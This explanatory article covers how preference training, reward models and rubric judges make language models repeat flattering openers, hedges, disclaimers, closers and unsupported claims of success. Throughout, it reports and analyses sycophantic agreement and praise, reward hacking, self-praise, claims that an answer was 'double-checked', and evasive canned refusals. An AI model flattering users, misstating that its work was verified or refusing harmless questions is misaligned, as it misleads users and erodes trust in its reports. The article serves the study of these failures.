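# Stock Hedges, Disclaimers and Flattering Openers Favored by Reward Models

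## The phrases and the training process behind them

A stock phrase, such as "Great question!" or "I hope this helps", is a wording that recurs across many of a language model's answers and adds little or nothing specific to the question asked. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. In the later stages of training, developers sample answers from the model, have people or other programs score them, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Researchers suspect that this scoring spreads many of the stock phrases. It is less clear whether the preference for these phrases comes from the people who compared the answers, the program that learned from their choices, or both, and the source may differ between phrases.

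Suppose someone asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and gets this back:

> Great question! *(flattering opener)* Cooked rice will probably keep for three to four days, though this may vary. *(hedge)* This is general information only, so please consult a food safety professional. *(disclaimer)* I have double-checked this answer and it is accurate. *(claim of success)* I hope this helps! *(closer)*

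The answer is "three to four days". With a word or two changed, the rest would fit around an answer about mortgages.

### Five kinds of phrase

A flattering opener is a first sentence that praises the user or the question. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. It sorts praise by whether the target is the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). "Great question!" fits best as outcome praise, because it evaluates something the user made. "I understand why you feel that way" is not praise under this definition, because it acknowledges a feeling without evaluating anyone.

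Praise also differs from agreement. If the user had written that rice keeps for two weeks and the assistant had gone along with it, that would be agreement, with or without a compliment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim. It counts a case only when the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, which excludes cases where the model doesn't know the answer. The paper defines sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user is right. An assistant can compliment a question and then correct the person who asked it. Writers often call both behaviors "sycophancy" and then quote a finding about one as if it covered the other.

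Vennemeyer and colleagues estimate how much praise an exchange warrants, given the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that user, and count only praise beyond that amount as sycophantic. For example, praise for solving 5+5 can be fine for a child but not for a mathematics professor. A stock opener has a simpler fault, since it would have been the same whatever the question.

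A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, such as "it may be" or "I might be wrong". Some hedges report real uncertainty. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. The company also ranks the possible outcomes: a confident right answer is best, then a hedged right answer, then no answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer is worst. So a hedge costs something when the answer is right and is worth something when it is wrong. A hedge attached to every answer cannot help the reader tell those cases apart. "This may vary" in the rice answer gives no clue about what the time varies with, whereas "I'm less sure about rice with shellfish in it" would. (OpenAI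 has since revised the document, on August 18, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

Some softening phrases make a request gentler without making any factual claim less certain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes counseling dialogues in which a reply adds phrases like "I'm wondering if" and "not to challenge you" to a simple question. A word list used to find hedges will probably pick up these phrases along with expressions of uncertainty.

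A disclaimer limits what the answer should be used for, and it is useful if it would change what the reader does. "These times assume the rice went into the fridge soon after cooking" is useful because a reader whose rice stood out overnight will throw it away. Advice to consult a food safety professional about leftovers is not, because nobody will follow it. The same words can be useful in one answer and useless in another: "consult a doctor" can help someone with chest pain but not someone asking how many bones are in the hand. OpenAI asks its models to avoid empty disclaimers, such as a remark that writing efficient code for graphics chips takes a lot of study, on the grounds that they waste time and can sound condescending.

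A closer is a final courtesy or offer. It resembles a question the assistant needs answered, such as "When did you cook the rice?" *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* singles out the templated closing question "Anything else I can support you with?" as making a conversation feel scripted. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI marks "Anything else I can help you with?" as a good reply to a user who has said thank you, but marks nearly the same question as a bad reply to a user who has just said goodbye.

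A claim of success is a statement inside an answer that the answer is correct, was checked or meets the requirements. It is easy to confuse with a report of a check, which shows work the reader can repeat. In OpenAI's example of a good answer, an assistant solves x + y = 7 and x − y = 1, gets 4 and 3, and writes out that 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 − 3 = 1. The reader can redo those sums, whereas "I have double-checked this" includes nothing to redo. "I ran the tests and they all passed" falls between a claim and a report, because it names a specific check but doesn't establish that anyone ran it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) turns the difference between claims and reports into a grading rule. An AI judge, a general language model prompted to grade answers, has to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marks as satisfied, and the researchers withdraw the credit if the quotation is missing, is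 only a heading, or asks for an answer without giving one.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference optimization means training a model to produce answers that get higher scores from a reward model, an AI judge or human raters, who compare or score answers. The standard version goes back to work such as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

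They began with GPT-3, a model pretrained on a broad range of internet text. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result served as the reference model, the starting point from which later training should not stray too far. Then came the preference stage:

1. The researchers sampled several answers to the same prompt from the model.
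2. Raters ranked them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. They trained the policy, the model that actually writes the answers, to earn high numbers from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

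Step 3 rests on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. With a gap of one point, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response is about 73%, and with a gap of two it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as well as possible.

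The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If both answers begin with "Great question!" and the opener adds the same amount to each score, it cancels out, and the rater's choice provides no information about whether the opener is any good. Raters therefore have few chances to vote against a phrase that already appears in nearly every answer.

Human raters take no part in step 4. The InstructGPT researchers used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels, so the policy's reward came from the reward model's predictions of what raters would have chosen. Those predictions can be wrong, and even a small error can matter because training applies it repeatedly. When training raises the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking.

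### Two variations

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method trains the policy directly on the pairs: each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. A reward still exists, but only implicitly. Apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone, it equals

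β × log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ),

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy has become much more likely to write it than the reference model was.

An opener shared by both answers in a pair cancels exactly in this method. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the text before it, so two answers to the same prompt have the same probability up to the point where they diverge. A pair in which both answers start with "Great question!" therefore doesn't directly make the opener more or less likely. Shared closers don't cancel exactly, because different text precedes them.

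Direct preference optimization removes one possible source of these phrases, the separate reward model, but a policy can still overlearn incidental features of the preferred answers in a limited set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also note that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own. A developer who does so inherits the preferences of raters hired by others to judge answers from other developers' models.

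The other variation replaces pairwise comparisons with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and an AI judge decides whether the new answer meets each one. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. A rice rubric might have one criterion of each sort: a correct storage time (essential), advice on cooling (important), advice on reheating (optional) and no unsafe suggestions (pitfall). An answer that meets all of them except the advice on cooling earns (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.76.

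"Great question!" can change a checklist score only if a criterion concerns it or the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the judge reads all the criteria and gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10, which leaves more room for a pleasant tone to affect the score.

Rubrics can also target specific stock phrases. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prints rules that forbid opening compliments such as "Good question!" and any clause explaining why the response is good. The rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedges like "I might be wrong". The developers acknowledge that this grading may favor answers that sound confident even when the subject is uncertain.

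The people and programs that hand out scores are easy to mix up, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Who or what scores | Basis for the score | How a stock phrase could earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rater (a person) | Instructions and personal judgment | The rater likes it, or the instructions favor it |
| Reward model (a network fitted to comparisons) | Patterns in past choices by raters or an AI judge | The phrase accompanied winning answers, whether or not it caused the wins |
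| AI judge (a general language model with a prompt) | Its own earlier training, its prompt and often a rubric | The judge takes the phrase as evidence of quality, or the rubric rewards it |

### Where a phrase can come from

Scoring only partly explains these phrases, since a model may have learned them before anyone scores its outputs. There are at least six possible sources.

- Pretraining text. People were closing forum posts with "hope this helps" long before chat assistants existed. This source can stay active late in training, too: Ouyang and colleagues mixed further updates on pretraining text into the final stage of InstructGPT.
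- Example answers used for fine-tuning. If the contractors who write them open politely, the model learns to open politely. Where another model wrote the examples, its habits come along.
- Instructions to raters. The InstructGPT team put helpfulness first during training, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater told to watch for harmful advice may dutifully choose the answer with "consult a doctor" in it and find the phrase tiresome all the same.
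- Raters' own taste. Instructions run out, and Ouyang and colleagues expected their raters to use their best judgment from there.
- Errors of the reward model or AI judge. With rubrics, some apparent errors belong to somebody else. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge that credits a criterion the answer does not meet from a rubric that omits something important, such as conciseness. In the case of the omission the judge may apply every criterion correctly and still let padding through, and the fault lies with the rubric.
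- Product decisions. As Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, explain, OpenAI uses the *Model Spec* to guide default personality and style along with weightier matters. In that document OpenAI warns against flattery, yet two of the model answers it approves begin with "Good question!" or "It's a good question!" A business that builds on the model can add wording of its own with no training at all. One of OpenAI's examples has a shop instruct its customer service assistant to use empathetic language when it turns down a refund.

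### What a count leaves open

Several causes could lead an assistant to open 30 of every 100 answers with "Great question!" The example answers it was trained on may have used the opener at that rate, with later scoring making no difference. The rate may have started at 5 in 100 and risen because raters enjoyed the compliment. Or raters may not have cared about the opener, but the more thorough answers in their comparisons happened to include it more often, so the reward model learned to score the opener highly when raters were favoring thoroughness. A line in the product's standing instructions would also produce the same rate.

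A phrase's frequency can also mislead about whether the reward model favors or penalizes it. A phrase with a low score may still be common because it started out very common and the penalty for diverging from the reference model slowed its decline. If the policy seldom generated a phrase during training, it was seldom rewarded for it, so the phrase may be rare despite a high score.

Counting how often a phrase appears before and after each training stage helps narrow down its source. If the phrase becomes much more common only in the preference stage, pretraining and the example answers cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining possible causes are the raters, their instructions and the reward model, which all act through the same scores. To distinguish the raters' influence from the reward model's, researchers need both to score the same two answers, as alike as possible except that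 one contains the phrase. The distinction matters because new instructions to raters will not remove an opener that the raters never favored.

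## Why a small reward advantage becomes a habit

A phrase that raters prefer slightly can end up in most of an assistant's answers. The trained policy's probabilities depend exponentially on reward, so a small gap in score can become a large gap in frequency. This happens whether the gap reflects the raters' taste or an error in the reward model.

Suppose "Great question!" adds 0.4 to the reward of every answer that opens with it. If two answers differ only in the opener, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater will prefer the one with the opener with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 0.60. Someone who saw only ten such choices could easily miss the preference.

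### From a reward gap to a frequency

As Rafailov and colleagues write the objective, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. The divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. This penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps preserve variety. The policy that strikes the best balance is

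π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

As before, π_ref is the reference model's probability for an answer, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. The prompt is x, y is a complete answer, r(x, y) is its reward, and π*(y | x) is its probability under the best policy. The function exp raises e to the power in parentheses. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

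Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on the later stages of training. Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum, so the formula applies to it too.

Suppose a phrase adds a bonus b to the reward, and the reference model's answers with and without the phrase are otherwise equally good. Training then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(b/β). If the phrase opens 5% of the reference model's answers, its odds are 1 to 19. With b = 0.4 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^4, or about 55. The odds become 55 to 19, so the phrase opens about 74% of the trained model's answers.

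| β | Share of answers if the phrase adds 0.4 | Share if it subtracts 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.002% |

The last row is not extreme, since Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed setting in open-instruct, a public code base for this kind of training. At that setting, a bonus of only 0.15, equivalent to a preference of about 54 to 46, would put the phrase in half of all answers. Values of β from different projects are hard to compare, though, because the effect depends on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

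The share stops at 74% in the third row because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average reward. Moving from 5% to 74% raises the reward by 0.28 and incurs a penalty of 0.17, a net gain of 0.11. Moving from 5% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.38 but incur a penalty of 0.30, a net gain of only 0.08.

The formula also suggests why a habit settles on one wording. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that training toward this optimum leaves the relative probability of two answers unchanged if they have the same reward. Suppose the reference model opens 4% of answers with "Great question!" and 1% with "What a thoughtful thing to ask!", and both earn the bonus of 0.4. At β = 0.1, these shares rise to about 59% and 15%. Most of the increase goes to the wording that was already more common,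 even though both earn the same reward.

Developers can also use a reward model without any training, through best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference model, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If 5% of drafts contain the phrase and an answer with it always scores higher than one without, best-of-16 selects an answer with the phrase 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, of the time. This is the maximum, because the other 44% of the time no draft contains the phrase. A bonus of 0.4 would have a much smaller effect if the rest of the answer mattered more to the score. For example, if the remaining scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the phrase's share from 5% to only about 9%.

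### Where real training departs from the formula

The worked example makes three assumptions that don't hold exactly: the bonus is constant, the two groups of answers are otherwise equally good, and training reaches the optimum.

The bonus surely varies by prompt. Praise that suits a student's question about black holes would be badly out of place in a reply to someone describing chest pain. The assumption of equal quality matters more for working out who rewards a phrase. Suppose the reference model tends to open its more thorough answers with "Great question!", and those answers score 0.4 higher because they are thorough. The table would be the same, even though neither the raters nor the reward model favors the opener itself. Training would make the opener more common only because it makes those whole answers more likely. A paired test that adds or removes only the phrase would find no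 preference for it.

A policy could learn to keep the thoroughness and drop the praise, but doing so would not bring it closer to the optimum. Training noise may strengthen such associations. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), when one reward covers a whole answer and the training program's running estimate of that reward is poor, an update pushes the probabilities of most of the answer's tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) in the same direction. An opener in an answer that happens to score well therefore gets some of the credit. Over many samples, this credit should mostly average out unless the opener really does appear more often in good answers.

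Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, which leaves the share somewhere between its starting value and the one in the table. The share can also end up higher than the table predicts. A neural network cannot represent every possible set of probabilities, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β such a network tends to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs, more narrowly than the formula predicts. This is a qualitative prediction about rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, so it gives a reason to expect stronger habits but doesn't measure them.

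Some developers now set β to zero. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to K3 have no penalty for diverging from the reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out. The formula has no finite answer at β = 0. In an idealized run where each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(step size × reward), the amount of training plays the role of 1/β. Ten updates with a step size of 1 produce the same policy as β = 0.1, and further updates make the phrase still more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing reward creates the pressure toward a few outputs and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. However,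 much of the training without a penalty uses rewards that a program can verify, such as passing a software test, which give no bonus for "I hope this helps".

### When optimization increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens without a constant bonus. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure behind InstructGPT.) The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can, and the model either agrees or corrects the user.

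Their first theorem applies to any property of an answer. The change in its average level, from the reference model to the optimum, equals the covariance between the property and exp(r/β) across the reference model's answers, divided by Z. For a property that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of agreeing answers in the reference model, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the corrections. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so a large β in their paper means strong optimization.) Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Since the exponential gives the most weight to the highest rewards, the condition is roughly that agreeing answers are overrepresented among the top scorers.

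When optimization is weak, comparing mean rewards is enough to predict whether agreement grows. Strong optimization can reverse the result. In the paper's counterexample, with illustrative numbers, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The mean reward is 1 for agreeing answers and 0.15 for corrections. At β = 1, m₁ (for agreeing answers) is 2.7 and m₀ (for corrections) is 2.0, so agreement grows. Under the stronger optimization at β = 0.5, m₁ is 7.4 and m₀ is 21, so agreement shrinks, because the few excellent corrections now raise m₀ above m₁.

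Optimization can only amplify an existing reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the raters' comparisons. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the probability that raters choose the agreeing one into log-odds, then average the results. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the difference in mean reward. Winning most comparisons does not guarantee a positive average. If 95% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so fawning that they win only one time in 10,000, agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

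The reward model can even reverse what the raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the preferences run in a circle: one answer beats a second 98% of the time, the second beats a third 94% of the time, and the third beats the first 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, and the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower than correction, even though the raters' average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32. The case is artificial, but it shows that collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not always make the reward model match their preferences.

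The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the one training would otherwise have reached, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. Finding a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong. They did not train a model with either version.

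To test the condition, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt with a false belief and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. The researchers then ran best-of-N sampling on a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others, as expected from the theory. The reward models are small by current standards, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to those in use today. The researchers also note that they used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or contained fewer hedges. Part of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for tone.

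### From agreement to stock phrases

The first theorem also applies to disclaimers, because nothing in it depends on agreement with the user. The same condition determines whether they spread. The factor p × (1 − p) still applies too, so a phrase that the reference model almost never writes becomes only slightly more common at first. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 raises a phrase's frequency from one answer in 10,000 to about one in 200.

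The finding that 30–40% of prompts favor agreement does not carry over to stock phrases. Unlike agreeing with a false belief, opening with "Great question!" doesn't make an answer less accurate, so rewarding accuracy does not directly discourage it. A hedge such as "This may be wrong" changes what the answer claims, so a reward model could favor it on hard questions and penalize it on easy ones.

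The reasons raters might favor agreement only partly apply to stock phrases. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement grows more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. "Great question!" compliments that same rater, so this arrangement might also favor praise, but it is hard to see why it would favor "consult a doctor."

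The remedy is in one respect easier to apply to phrases than to agreement, because a simple text search can find "I hope this helps", while detecting agreement takes judgment. In the worked example, the right penalty is 0.4, the size of the bonus, and it returns the phrase to its original 5%. But the policy could switch to a wording that the search misses, and a blanket penalty on hedges would also suppress informative ones.

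### Preference information in the first tokens

This arithmetic is the same wherever a phrase appears in an answer. Yet openers are among the most familiar stock phrases, possibly because training acts mainly on the beginning of an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found evidence that seems to support this explanation. They took public datasets of paired preferred and rejected answers, kept only the first part of each answer, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They then measured how often each model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between full answers.

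| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (human-written answers) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Half of each answer was about as useful as the whole, and for RLHFlow it was more useful. The SHP result suggests that this pattern isn't limited to text written by language models. A separate test on UltraFeedback used a reward model for each of four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. Average accuracy was 88% with full answers and 70.5% with only the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth preserved a little over half of the advantage over chance.

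Direct preference optimization also worked about as well on the first halves of answers as on full answers, but training on only the first quarters brought no improvement. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline's. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full answers, 25.2% after training on the first halves and 21.1% after training on the first quarters. In another model trained with direct preference optimization, they found that token probabilities differed most from the reference model's at the start of an answer, and that the difference shrank as the answer went on.

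This is weak evidence about openers. The first tenth of a 300-word answer is 30 words, which often include the answer itself, while "Great question!" is only two. In Qi and colleagues' illustration, which asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the first sentence of each answer already shows which is right. With Skywork, accuracy also fell on the ordinary chat comparisons, where one might expect openers to matter, from 81% with full answers to 73% with halves and 60% with quarters. Total accuracy held up when answers were cut to 50% and 40% of their length because accuracy on reasoning rose.

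Theory suggests that a phrase's early position in an answer is not enough by itself to make it a habit. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, studied why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and proved that the training signal at a token depends on how much choosing that token changes the expected final score. Once the score is settled, later tokens receive no signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about early tokens for direct preference optimization. Both papers study harmful requests, where the first words of a reply largely determine whether it is a refusal.

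The training signal still reaches a closer that changes the reward. If "I hope this helps" adds 0.4, the score is not settled until the answer includes or omits it. Young also shows that a fixed reward for certain tokens late in an answer shifts their log-odds in proportion to that reward, the same rule that produced 74% for the opener. A closer with the same starting share and bonus should therefore grow just as much. If openers do spread faster than closers, the more likely reasons are a larger bonus, a higher starting share or a stronger association with good answers. Deleting the first sentence from both answers in every pair and retraining would help separate the effect of the opener from that of the early content, but Qi and colleagues cut answers only from the end.

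## What developers found when they read their models' outputs

The theory predicts that a phrase with a small reward bonus will spread. Since 2022, several developers have read their models' answers and found phrases that had spread, or seemed to have. Reading alone can show that a phrase is common but not why, and although most of these developers named a suspected cause, few tested it.

### Hedges and refusals blamed on instructions to raters

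While testing the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes hedged on simple questions. One question was what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, but the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, citing unpredictable factors such as what the pumpkin was made of. It then offered several outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it.

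The developers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. If so, the reward model accurately reproduced their choices. The instructions could also have led raters to reward hedges only on uncertain questions, and the reward model may have wrongly extended the preference to questions that weren't uncertain, such as those about pumpkins.

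Ouyang and colleagues tested neither possibility. They printed GPT-3's answer for comparison, but that answer, which claims that pumpkins are strong magnets, is a poor baseline. The final model had also been fine-tuned on answers written by contractors, who followed the researchers' instructions for that task too, so the hedging could have started before anyone compared two answers. The researchers picked the question because it illustrated the fault, so the example doesn't show how often the model hedged. They expected more training data on the model's worst failures to greatly reduce the problem.

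Another example from Ouyang and colleagues shows that a hedge can have little to do with accuracy. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model said there was no clear answer, cited unnamed experts and left the matter to each individual. It mentioned a lack of scientific evidence but did not question whether people should eat socks. The researchers present this as a failure to notice a false premise.

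Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, came closer to testing the effect of rater instructions, though for canned refusals rather than hedges. Its early models often replied to sensitive questions with lines such as "I can't answer that". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blame the way the company had collected comparisons. It had simply asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer. An empty refusal is harmless, so the resulting data probably taught the reward model to favor evasion. The researchers mention another possible cause, which is that workers had chosen the more harmful reply to continue from at each step of the conversations they were rating.

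For a new round of evaluation, the researchers changed the instructions, telling workers to prefer the more open and thoughtful answer over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old human comparisons fell later in training. The researchers suspect the model was becoming more and more evasive, which the new instructions penalized.

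This makes it plausible that a refusal can win under one set of instructions and lose under another. But the company had also changed its workforce. The old comparisons came mainly from workers on the freelance marketplaces Upwork and Mechanical Turk, and the new ones from the data company Surge AI. The researchers also used the new instructions only for evaluation, so they had no model trained on the new preferences to compare with the old one.

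### Comfort phrases from an AI judge

*Constitutional AI* mainly describes a method that replaces human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. The model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

When they trained the policy against this reward model for too long, it began to scold the user in some answers and to include boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in others. The boilerplate could appear in replies to most of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model says no and explains why racism is harmful. It then assures the user that they are "valued and worthy" exactly as they are and offers to listen if they want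 to talk more.

Bai and colleagues attribute the boilerplate to over-training, in which the policy kept raising its reward after higher reward had stopped meaning better answers. The comfort phrases are more likely to have come from the AI judge than from human raters, who had compared answers only for helpfulness. Human preferences could still have contributed, because a single reward model learned from both the human and the AI comparisons, and one version of the judge was a model trained on human feedback.

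To try to fix this, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, used 16 principles instead of one, and limited how confident the judge's labels could be. A judge that reasons in writing before choosing usually ends up almost certain, with a probability near 0 or 1 for each answer, so the researchers restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this might help. A label of 99% pulls the scores of two answers toward a gap of 4.6 points, and a label of 60% toward a gap of 0.4. With smaller gaps, the policy gains less from repeating whatever the judge rates highly. Since most of the judge's labels were near the extremes, the limit shrinks nearly all the gaps, much as a larger β would. It should therefore curb an over-rewarded phrase whatever the cause, so its success doesn't show why the phrase was over-rewarded.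 Bai and colleagues judged the improvement by reading answers and did not report how often the comfort phrases appeared before and after.

### Apologies in recycled training data

Models wrote most of the answers Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the early rounds of fine-tuning, the team noticed too many emojis and exclamation points in the training data, and an overly apologetic tone. They identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", then adjusted the proportion of examples that contained them.

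Meta's method of producing this data could amplify a small preference. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers from its latest chat model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. It then used the selected answers to train the next model, and went through six rounds of training in all.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, a phrase that added 0.4 to the reward rose from 5% of answers to about 9%. If each new model wrote the phrase as often as the selected answers did, the share would reach about three-quarters after six rounds of selection. This is only an illustration, since Meta did not publish the share of answers with apologies or the scores its reward model gave them.

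In a later filter for high-quality examples, the team used both the reward model and a version of Llama 3 prompted to act as a judge. The two often disagreed, and the team kept any example that either one rated highly. The filter could therefore also have let through a stock phrase that raised only one model's rating.

Meta's remedy, removing some of the apologies from the data, doesn't help identify where they came from. It should make the next model apologize less whether the source was the reward model's preferences, the habits of the models that wrote the answers, or people. Meta gave no figures for how well the remedy worked.

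*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a similar drift without naming any phrases. The developers observed that training only on model-generated answers tends to produce a recognizably "model-like" style, often verbose and formulaic. They added answers by human experts as examples of good style. This remedy would make sense whether models were picking up these habits from one another or a reward model had favored them in the first place.

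### Rubicon: praise in the highest-scoring answers

A team at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group looked for phrases that earned undeserved reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe training Rubicon-preview, a 30-billion-parameter model, with more than 10,000 rubrics. Much of the training was on tasks without a single correct answer, such as creative writing and emotional support, and AI judges scored the responses.

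In early training runs, which focused on a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers responded in four steps:

1. They collected answers with anomalously high rewards from the early runs.
2. They sorted the recurring tricks into categories.
3. They wrote a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric" that describes those tricks.
4. They applied this rubric in all later, more complex stages of training.

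The defense rubric targets praise for the user's question at the start of an answer and praise for the answer itself. An AI judge checks for each separately.

To find opening praise, the judge checks whether the first sentence compliments the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the subject. This test is narrower than the usual meaning of a flattering opener. It would miss "You're clearly a careful thinker", which praises the person, and any compliment in the second sentence.

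The judge searches the whole answer for three forms of self-praise. The first is a plain statement that the response is good, such as a sentence introducing "a well-structured and comprehensive response". The second is a note that the answer is complete, well structured or well sourced. The third is a bold label, such as "Tone", followed by praise of the answer. Some of these are claims of success, such as a note that the response is accurate and follows the latest guidelines.

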